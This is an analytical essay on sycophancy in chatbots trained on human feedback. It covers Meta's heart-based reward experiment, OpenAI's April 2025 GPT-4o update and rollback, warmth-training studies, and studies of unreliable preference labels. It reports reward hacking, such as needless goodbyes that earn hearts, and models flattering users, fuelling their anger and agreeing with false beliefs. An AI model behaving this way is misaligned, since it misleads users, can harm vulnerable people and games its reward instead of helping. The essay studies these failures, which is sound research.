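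The researchers chose hearts because they were common enough to collect, clearly positive, and associated with users coming back. They checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for factors such as how many messages they sent that day. If a user's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down ratings, they were 7% lower.

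The differences are modest, although Han and colleagues call the positive correlations strong. Ten percentage points is the difference between a user who gives hearts to one answer in ten and a user who gives none, and 8% higher odds would raise a 50% chance of returning to 52%. The correlations may also arise because people who already like the chatbot both leave hearts and return. In that case, changing the answers to earn more hearts would not necessarily bring anyone back.

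When one answer had received a heart and another had not, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed when it tested those versions on users. None of the ten had been optimised directly for hearts, so this result could not show how P[Love] would perform as a training target.

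### What more weight on hearts changed

The researchers trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three used a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, weighted at 0.7, and a safety reward model, weighted at 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight given to P[Love]. During training, the policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

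Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
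| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 19% to 37%. For the moderate version it is less than 1% to 19%, so the true effect may have been very small. Both intervals assume that messages are independent. If some users sent many messages and left many hearts, the real uncertainty is greater.

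Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the losses by converting a difference in scores into the chance that an annotator would prefer the lower-scoring answer. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which corresponds to a 44% chance, so it was only somewhat worse by annotators' standards. For the moderate version, the chance is 48%.

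Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions trained on hearts. One reason may be that P[Love] gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried with little success to filter such cases out of the training data, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The most visible change was in tone. The answers became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier confirmed the shift. Average length changed by no more than 2%. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, length had mattered far more than cheerfulness. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where a friendly tone is a large part of what people want.

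The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye after each message. In another example, the user greeted the chatbot and the higher-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

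The cause was a correlation in the training data. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but P[Love] learned to associate it with the farewell. Han and colleagues call the result reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes reward models that had learned to score jargon highly in a similar way.

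The farewells probably explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If answers with "bye" remained twice as likely to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Some farewells use other words, but most of the rise must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone.

### Hearts and factual accuracy

P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style. In the marked messages they read, users had also left hearts on factual answers that seemed correct. But people who ask a question usually do not know the answer, so they often cannot tell whether the response they are rewarding is accurate.

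Han and colleagues respond that developers should use P[Love] only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They write that using it alone would give too much weight to a narrow quality that is mostly positive tone. They followed this advice only in part, because their own training included no separate reward for factual accuracy. The helpfulness reward presumably covered accuracy partly, but it was trained on annotators' judgments, and the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

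Han and colleagues do not list accuracy among their metrics for the three versions either, so we cannot tell whether the more cheerful versions made more factual mistakes, let alone whether the warmth caused them.

The way the researchers combined the rewards may also have weakened the safeguard. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently did not score the answers that the policy wrote to earn hearts. An answer that said goodbye for no reason could therefore score well without being penalised for unhelpfulness. For future work, the researchers suggest counting P[Love] in an answer's favour only if the answer also has a high helpfulness score.

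These results fit the affect heuristic only loosely, because nobody asked these users to judge an answer's merits. A heart may be an honest report that a message felt nice. The mistake comes if a developer later treats that report as a measure of how good the answer was. Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction and don't claim that they measure quality.

The experiment provides even less evidence about the confirmation heuristic. A chatbot can become more cheerful without becoming more sycophantic, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether answers agreed with users' beliefs or whether the versions trained on hearts were more likely to endorse a false claim.

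### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI included a reward based on users' reactions in an update that reached all of ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. The company published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. To train an update, OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had already used such ratings, which it describes in its first account as part of how it normally teaches its models. The update also included more recent data and changes involving memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations.

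The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests of capability and behaviour. The company then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the chatbot. The results suggested that users liked the update.

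A test of this kind was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because OpenAI judged the model partly by its ratings, and the new reward had trained it to earn good ones. If the model had learned to earn them by flattering people, the flattery would have counted as an improvement. OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation specifically for sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each model before release. Some of these testers said the new version felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. By OpenAI's account, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

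The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users immediately complained about unearned praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

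Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem quickly by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and their account of the testing differs somewhat from OpenAI's. They report that the version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the newspaper's sources suggest staff had identified the problem more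 precisely than OpenAI's wording implies.

### How much OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI's second account separates what the company did from what it thinks went wrong. The table lists the main claims about the cause.

| Claim | How OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Stated as fact |
| Several changes that looked good separately produced sycophancy together | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
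| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User ratings made the shift larger | "Likely", because such ratings can sometimes favour agreeable answers |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, without evidence of a broad increase |

In the first account, which is more definite, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became overly supportive as a result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further and report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that the cause was the excessive weight given to exchanges users had liked. They do not describe an experiment supporting this. The teams may have run one, but OpenAI's accounts include neither the new reward's weight nor a comparison with the same update trained without it.

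Meta made this comparison with its three weights. The result supports part of OpenAI's explanation, since it shows that a reward from users' reactions can noticeably change a chatbot's personality even when helpfulness and safety rewards stay in place. But Meta's chatbot became cheerful, while OpenAI described a model that fuelled users' anger. That sounds more like a model that had learned to go along with whatever users already felt or believed.

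The new reward also cannot explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. OpenAI introduced the additional thumbs reward only in April, so GG must have become sycophantic for other reasons, possibly including earlier uses of the same ratings.

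After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The company also planned to change the reward, saying it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it uses the rate at which people return, a sycophantic model may still do well, because HH improved that rate and Meta found that people who left hearts were slightly more likely to come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,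 in which the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence that a chatbot is good for people, although it does not prove that heavy use harmed them.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o for a long time. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days, after users protested that GPT-5 was colder. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, and that the plan led to another protest. A measure of long-term satisfaction would probably have counted these users among the most satisfied.

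### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

OpenAI published its first sycophancy figures after the rollback in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. To train GPT-5, the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling those on ChatGPT and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

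These reductions are large, and the online figures come from real conversations, but OpenAI called those figures preliminary. GPT-5's training also makes all the scores harder to interpret. If the program that graded the tests resembled the one that supplied the training reward, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of sycophancy that the grader recognised. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation can exploit a detector's errors in this way.

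OpenAI continued to learn from its users with GPT-5, which includes a router that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. User preferences affect the content of answers less directly when used to train a router than when used to reward the answers themselves.

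OpenAI has also tried using reactions to find errors. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a reasoning model reads users' responses to ChatGPT, looks for signs that ChatGPT did something wrong, and tries to diagnose the failure. A complaint leads to an investigation instead of directly lowering a score. The method should work less well for sycophancy than for many other faults, because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain.

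Much of OpenAI's later published testing concerns mental health, which overlaps with sycophancy but is not the same, since a model could discourage emotional dependence and still praise a bad business plan. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of tests for emotional reliance, or unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reported scores on this measure of 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant, where higher is better.

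OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a broader public test in September 2026, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the test contains 1,215 artificial conversations, just over half of them about non-acute situations. For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. Some criteria cover reality testing, such as whether the model helps a person check a belief that may be false, which is close to avoiding inappropriate agreement.

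OpenAI also asked 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support what they thought of answers to the less serious conversations. The researchers concluded that these views complement professional judgement but cannot replace clinical and safety guidance. This gives users' preferences a much smaller role than they had in the decision to release HH. Diario TI points out, though, that OpenAI designed the test, published the results and used its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade the answers.

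Outside tests also indicate progress. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 model versions from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce also found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

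According to the same report, at least 13 lawsuits allege that GPT-4o caused harm. These cases may eventually reveal more about how OpenAI trained the model, but the allegations do not establish that ChatGPT caused the harm or that user ratings caused the behaviour at issue.

### Whether a personal stake makes users worse judges

Users who left hearts and thumbs were rating answers to their own messages. A user who has already told their family about a business plan may feel hurt or embarrassed when an answer criticises it, and so has more reason to reward a supportive answer than a paid annotator who invented a plan for the task. Both heuristics could be stronger for such a user, who believes in the plan and enjoys the praise.

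The evidence that a personal stake increases people's preference for approval is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters, who also judge answers to their own messages, favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims much more than Anthropic's paid annotators did, but that comparison may have involved only about a hundred pairs. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval raised the rated quality of an answer less when people discussed a conflict of their own than when they imagined being someone else. The experiments differed in other ways, including the use of live chats for people's own conflicts, but they do not show that a personal stake increases the preference.

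Having a stake in the outcome can also make people more careful, which may be why Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for extra support in mostly financial decisions. But users usually leave hearts and thumbs before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to advice about opening a café is unlikely to change it months later if the café fails.

Users who rate a single answer also have nothing to compare it with. An annotator who prefers flattery to a correction has at least seen the correction, whereas a ChatGPT user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may not know that a more critical one was possible. OpenAI's side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem only if one of the two answers is more critical.

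The people who react are not a random sample either. In Meta's data, hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model trained on those hearts mainly learns what people like in such conversations, and the policy may then apply the same style when somebody asks about a tax form. Anthropic's early data also came largely from a small group, but Anthropic knew who they were and could ask them to judge other kinds of conversation.

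Neither company has published a direct test of whether users' personal stake affects which answers they prefer. With users' consent, researchers could show the same two answers to the user who wrote the message and to a paid annotator, and ask both which is better. If users chose unwarranted agreement more often than annotators did, their personal stake would be a likely reason. Researchers could ask the users again a few weeks later to see how many still preferred the answer once they knew what had come of it.

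## Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

Meta's P[Love] reward made a chatbot more cheerful, but Han and colleagues did not report whether the chatbot also made more factual mistakes. A preference for pleasant answers does little harm unless making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. Two studies tested this by training models to be warm, but they reached different conclusions about what caused the errors that followed.

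### Warm rewrites of ordinary conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used supervised fine-tuning to make five models warmer: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users had donated. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 answers in a warmer style, with instructions to keep their meaning and facts, and the researchers checked 50 of the rewrites. They trained the models on these rewrites, without a reward model or human comparisons.

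The researchers expected training for warmth to cause errors because people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to seem kind. If warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together in a model's training text, training the model to use warm language could also make it more accommodating.

The models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), along with 125 prompts about conspiracy theories. They answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions,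 since all four averages are lower.

The researchers also asked each question with an added sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Question | Additional errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| No addition | 7.4 |
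| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single context, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

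Warmth training raised the error rate by 11 points when the user expressed a false belief. In the same analysis, it raised the error rate by 6.8 points even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only roughly four of the 11 points reflect greater sycophancy.

### The cold-trained controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the training data. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less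 reliable* (2025), included cold versions of only two models.

Other checks also point to tone as the cause of the extra errors. Warm answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

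The cold control shows that the style of the training answers matters, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from warmth. Concise, direct answers may suit factual questions especially well, so cold training could have hidden some damage done by the conversations themselves. The comparison is also less exact for GPT-4o, because training on cold answers was unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate. A version trained on the original answers would be a more neutral baseline.

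### The same conversations without a change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this baseline. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions of it. One kept the original answers, one used the warmth instructions from the earlier study, and an "adaptive" one matched the tone to the request. They trained three models on each version: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a Qwen3 8B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

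The table shows averages over the three models. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, for instance when a user asks for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. CounselBench consists of mental health questions, and GPT-4o rated the empathy of the answers from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive answers |
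|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| MASK honesty | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| CounselBench empathy | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original answers and training on the warm ones each lowered accuracy on the three factual tests by about six points on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test tasks. ShareGPT contains long conversations on all kinds of subjects, while most of the tests ask a single question with one right answer. In the abstract, they write that warmth is not the root cause. They are more cautious when discussing these results, concluding that the loss "reflects both corpus mismatch and tone choice, rather than warmth alone".

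This is a serious objection, because comparing warm models with untrained ones would have made the whole six-point loss look like an effect of warmth. But individual models differed from the averages. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen3 were four points less accurate after warm training than after training on the original answers, while the DeepSeek model was nine points more accurate.

The control may also be imperfect. The original answers came from a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier, whereas a language model had rewritten the warm ones. If rewriting also made the answers clearer or better organised, this could have offset any loss of accuracy from warmth.

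### Why the two controls can both be right

Shi and colleagues did not train a cold version, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on the original answers, so no model has been tested with both controls. The cold-trained models were also larger than those in the reply. They were GPT-4o, a large commercial system, and models with at least 32 billion parameters, while the models in the reply had about 8 billion. Smaller models may lose existing skills more easily. Llama 8B was the only model in the first study that did worse on MMLU after warmth training, and it had no cold control.

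The reply's models were also trained more heavily, on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points on GSM8K after training on the original answers, whereas none of the warm models in the first study dropped much on that test. The reply therefore shows that training on ShareGPT can reduce accuracy considerably, but not that it did so to the same extent in the earlier experiment.

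The question format may also matter. The reply used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave little room for a model to soften a correction or go along with the user. The first study used free-text answers for both, and found that warmth had little effect on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

The reply hardly tests the finding on false beliefs. Each prompt in its sycophancy test describes a person with certain views on politics, philosophy or language research, and the model then picks an answer to a question. The three models chose the answer matching the person's views about 95% of the time before any training, so training could hardly raise the rate. Most of these questions also have no agreed answer, so the test measures deference to opinions rather than acceptance of factual errors.

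### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues propose adapting a model's tone instead of making it warm everywhere. The model would answer factual and technical questions directly, correct users firmly, answer questions about medicine and safety professionally, and respond warmly only to personal or emotional messages.

A further test of the idea used 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, including problems from the training portions of GSM8K and MedQA. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one always warm and the other with an adaptive tone. Training on either set caused little loss on the factual tests. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, although practising similar questions may also have made up for some damage. This time there was no set written without a tone instruction.

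Tone still affected honesty. Always-warm training lowered the MASK score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for the DeepSeek model. The adaptive versions scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. The test had only 125 questions, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the direction was the same for all three models. The cause could be content as well as tone, because GPT-4o wrote new answers for each version. A firm answer probably corrects a mistaken user more clearly than a warm answer does.

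Adaptive training also made Llama less deferential, though it still chose the answer matching the user's views about 90% of the time. The gains in empathy were less convincing. On CounselBench, the adaptive versions of Llama and the DeepSeek model improved by no more than 0.1 points, and Qwen3 got worse.

### Emotional questions

Shi and colleagues created EMOFACT to see how models handle facts when a user is upset. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 test questions, giving 13,312 variants. They ran these on Llama, the DeepSeek model, and the warm and adaptive versions trained on the smaller dataset.

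Emotional sentences lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 1 to 5 points in all six models, and lowered accuracy on a set of medical reasoning questions in five of them. The untrained Llama fell from 43% to 29% on the medical questions, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. But the emotional sentences also raised honesty scores on MASK by 5 to 24 points.

The warm versions were not consistently more sensitive to emotion than the untrained ones, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when users were sad. But the smaller dataset had barely made these models warmer. Their CounselBench scores rose by 0.14 and 0.09 points, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 after training on the warm ShareGPT answers. EMOFACT did not include the models trained on ShareGPT, so it can't settle whether warmth makes models less reliable with sad users.

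### Rewarding empathy directly

The reply also contains a small experiment that is closer to RLHF. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using another language model as a judge to score its answers mainly for empathy. The judge also rated the answers' general quality, including accuracy, but had no reference answers to check them against.

Over 500 training steps, the CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty fell from 26% to 20%. The model did as well as before on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and slightly better on MedQA. A reward for empathy can therefore coincide with losses in factual recall and honesty, even when the reward includes a small accuracy component.

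The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one run of one model. It also lacks the kind of control that Shi and colleagues ask for in the earlier study. No second model was trained on the same emotional messages with a different reward, so we cannot tell whether the empathy reward or the messages caused the losses.

### What survives the exchange

The exchange weakens the claim that warmth accounts for the whole increase in errors after fine-tuning, but it does not show that warmth is harmless. The cold-trained models still outperformed the warm ones on the same conversations, and no one has yet compared the warm models' greater susceptibility to false beliefs with that of models trained on the original answers.

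Prompting a model to be warm provides further evidence, because it involves no training data that could cause a distribution shift. In the reply's tests, the first study's warmth instructions lowered Llama 8B's accuracy from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA, compared with a plain instruction to be accurate and concise. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only one to two points. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warmth instructions could reduce accuracy, though less consistently than training did.

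Warmth need not reduce accuracy. Both models scored higher on CounselBench, TruthfulQA and MedQA when told to put accuracy first and be supportive where appropriate than when given the plain instruction. However, reducing sycophancy may also reduce warmth. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, adjusted the internal activity of Llama 2 7B to make it less sycophantic. Its sycophancy score fell from 85% to 46%, and its warmth score fell from 61.5% to 26.5%. When they separated the two traits mathematically and raised warmth while reducing sycophancy, warmth recovered only to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%.

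Both main studies made warmth a target, so they describe a possible consequence of rewarding it, but they don't show how strongly annotators reward warmth or whether their ordinary choices would produce it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this. Shi and colleagues asked raters how empathetic each answer was, not which one they preferred. Making a model less warm would not necessarily remove the incentive to agree, since neutral wording did not make approval less appealing in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

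## Finding and discounting unreliable comparisons

Developers can also try to correct bias earlier, in the preference data. The agreement penalty, counterexample training and reward shaping all correct a reward that already reflects the annotators' habits. If developers could tell which comparisons a mental shortcut had influenced, they could give those comparisons less weight from the start. To find them, developers could examine the reasons annotators give for their choices and check whether annotators would make the same choices again.

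### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology to test how far annotators' reasons can be trusted. In the original experiment, people chose between two faces, and researchers secretly replaced the chosen face with the other one. People showed what psychologists call choice blindness: they failed to notice 87% of the swaps and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

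Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, who each judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with only the answer they had chosen and had to explain why it was better. Four times each, they saw the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. The table shows what their explanations referred to.

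| Explanation | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Matched the answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the rejected answer on the screen | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for being specific and accurate.

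The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something. Nine participants described the swap in the final questionnaire although they had not objected to any swap during the task. The page also showed only one answer, so participants could not look back at the pair, and some may have assumed the website had made a mistake.

Even so, the result weakens the case for using written justifications to find biased choices. If people can give sensible reasons for a choice they did not make, their reasons for a real choice may also be made up afterwards. An annotator who picked an answer because it flattered the user could sincerely write that it was clearer. The explanations were still somewhat informative, since 69 (62%) of the 111 that did not mention the swap but were specific enough to trace matched the participant's real choice.

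Having to write a justification might still make people choose more carefully, as may have happened in Community Alignment. Wu did not test this, because the study had no group that chose without explaining. The paper suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which would make it harder to fit the criteria to an answer they already like.

Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is a more direct sign of unreliable labels than the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed. The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because in ordinary annotation nobody replaces the chosen answer and the dataset records the original choice.

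### Damage that accuracy does not show

Wu then reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained reward models on the result, using DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16.3% wrong labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by only 4.5 points. Accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer scores higher. Random reversals, like random clicks, shrink the difference between the scores but usually leave the preferred answer ahead.

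Corrupting the labels did change which answers the reward models selected. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the corrupted reward models pick the best, and scored their picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were wrong. Yet every corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

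It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, DeBERTa changed its preferred answer in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs were the clearest. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most common in close calls, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, not from the human participants. This claim would fit the regression by Sharma and colleagues, in which agreement with the user worked like a tie-breaker.

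A bias that annotators share would be even harder to find than these random errors. Developers usually measure accuracy on comparisons held back from training, which the same annotators produced. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such a test cannot reveal a distortion that affects both sets of labels. A reward model that learns the annotators' preference for agreement may even score better on the test.

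### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotations do not record a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without a settled opinion may still answer because someone asked, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

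The paper proposes four tests of whether an annotator has a stable preference. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or ask about the same value through a different item. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

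The researchers compared the same person's ratings of very similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

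The PluriHarms figure includes pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other. Among the pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% differed by more than 30. These results come from only three pairs, so they may depend heavily on how those requests were worded.

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators. This changed the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if both halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

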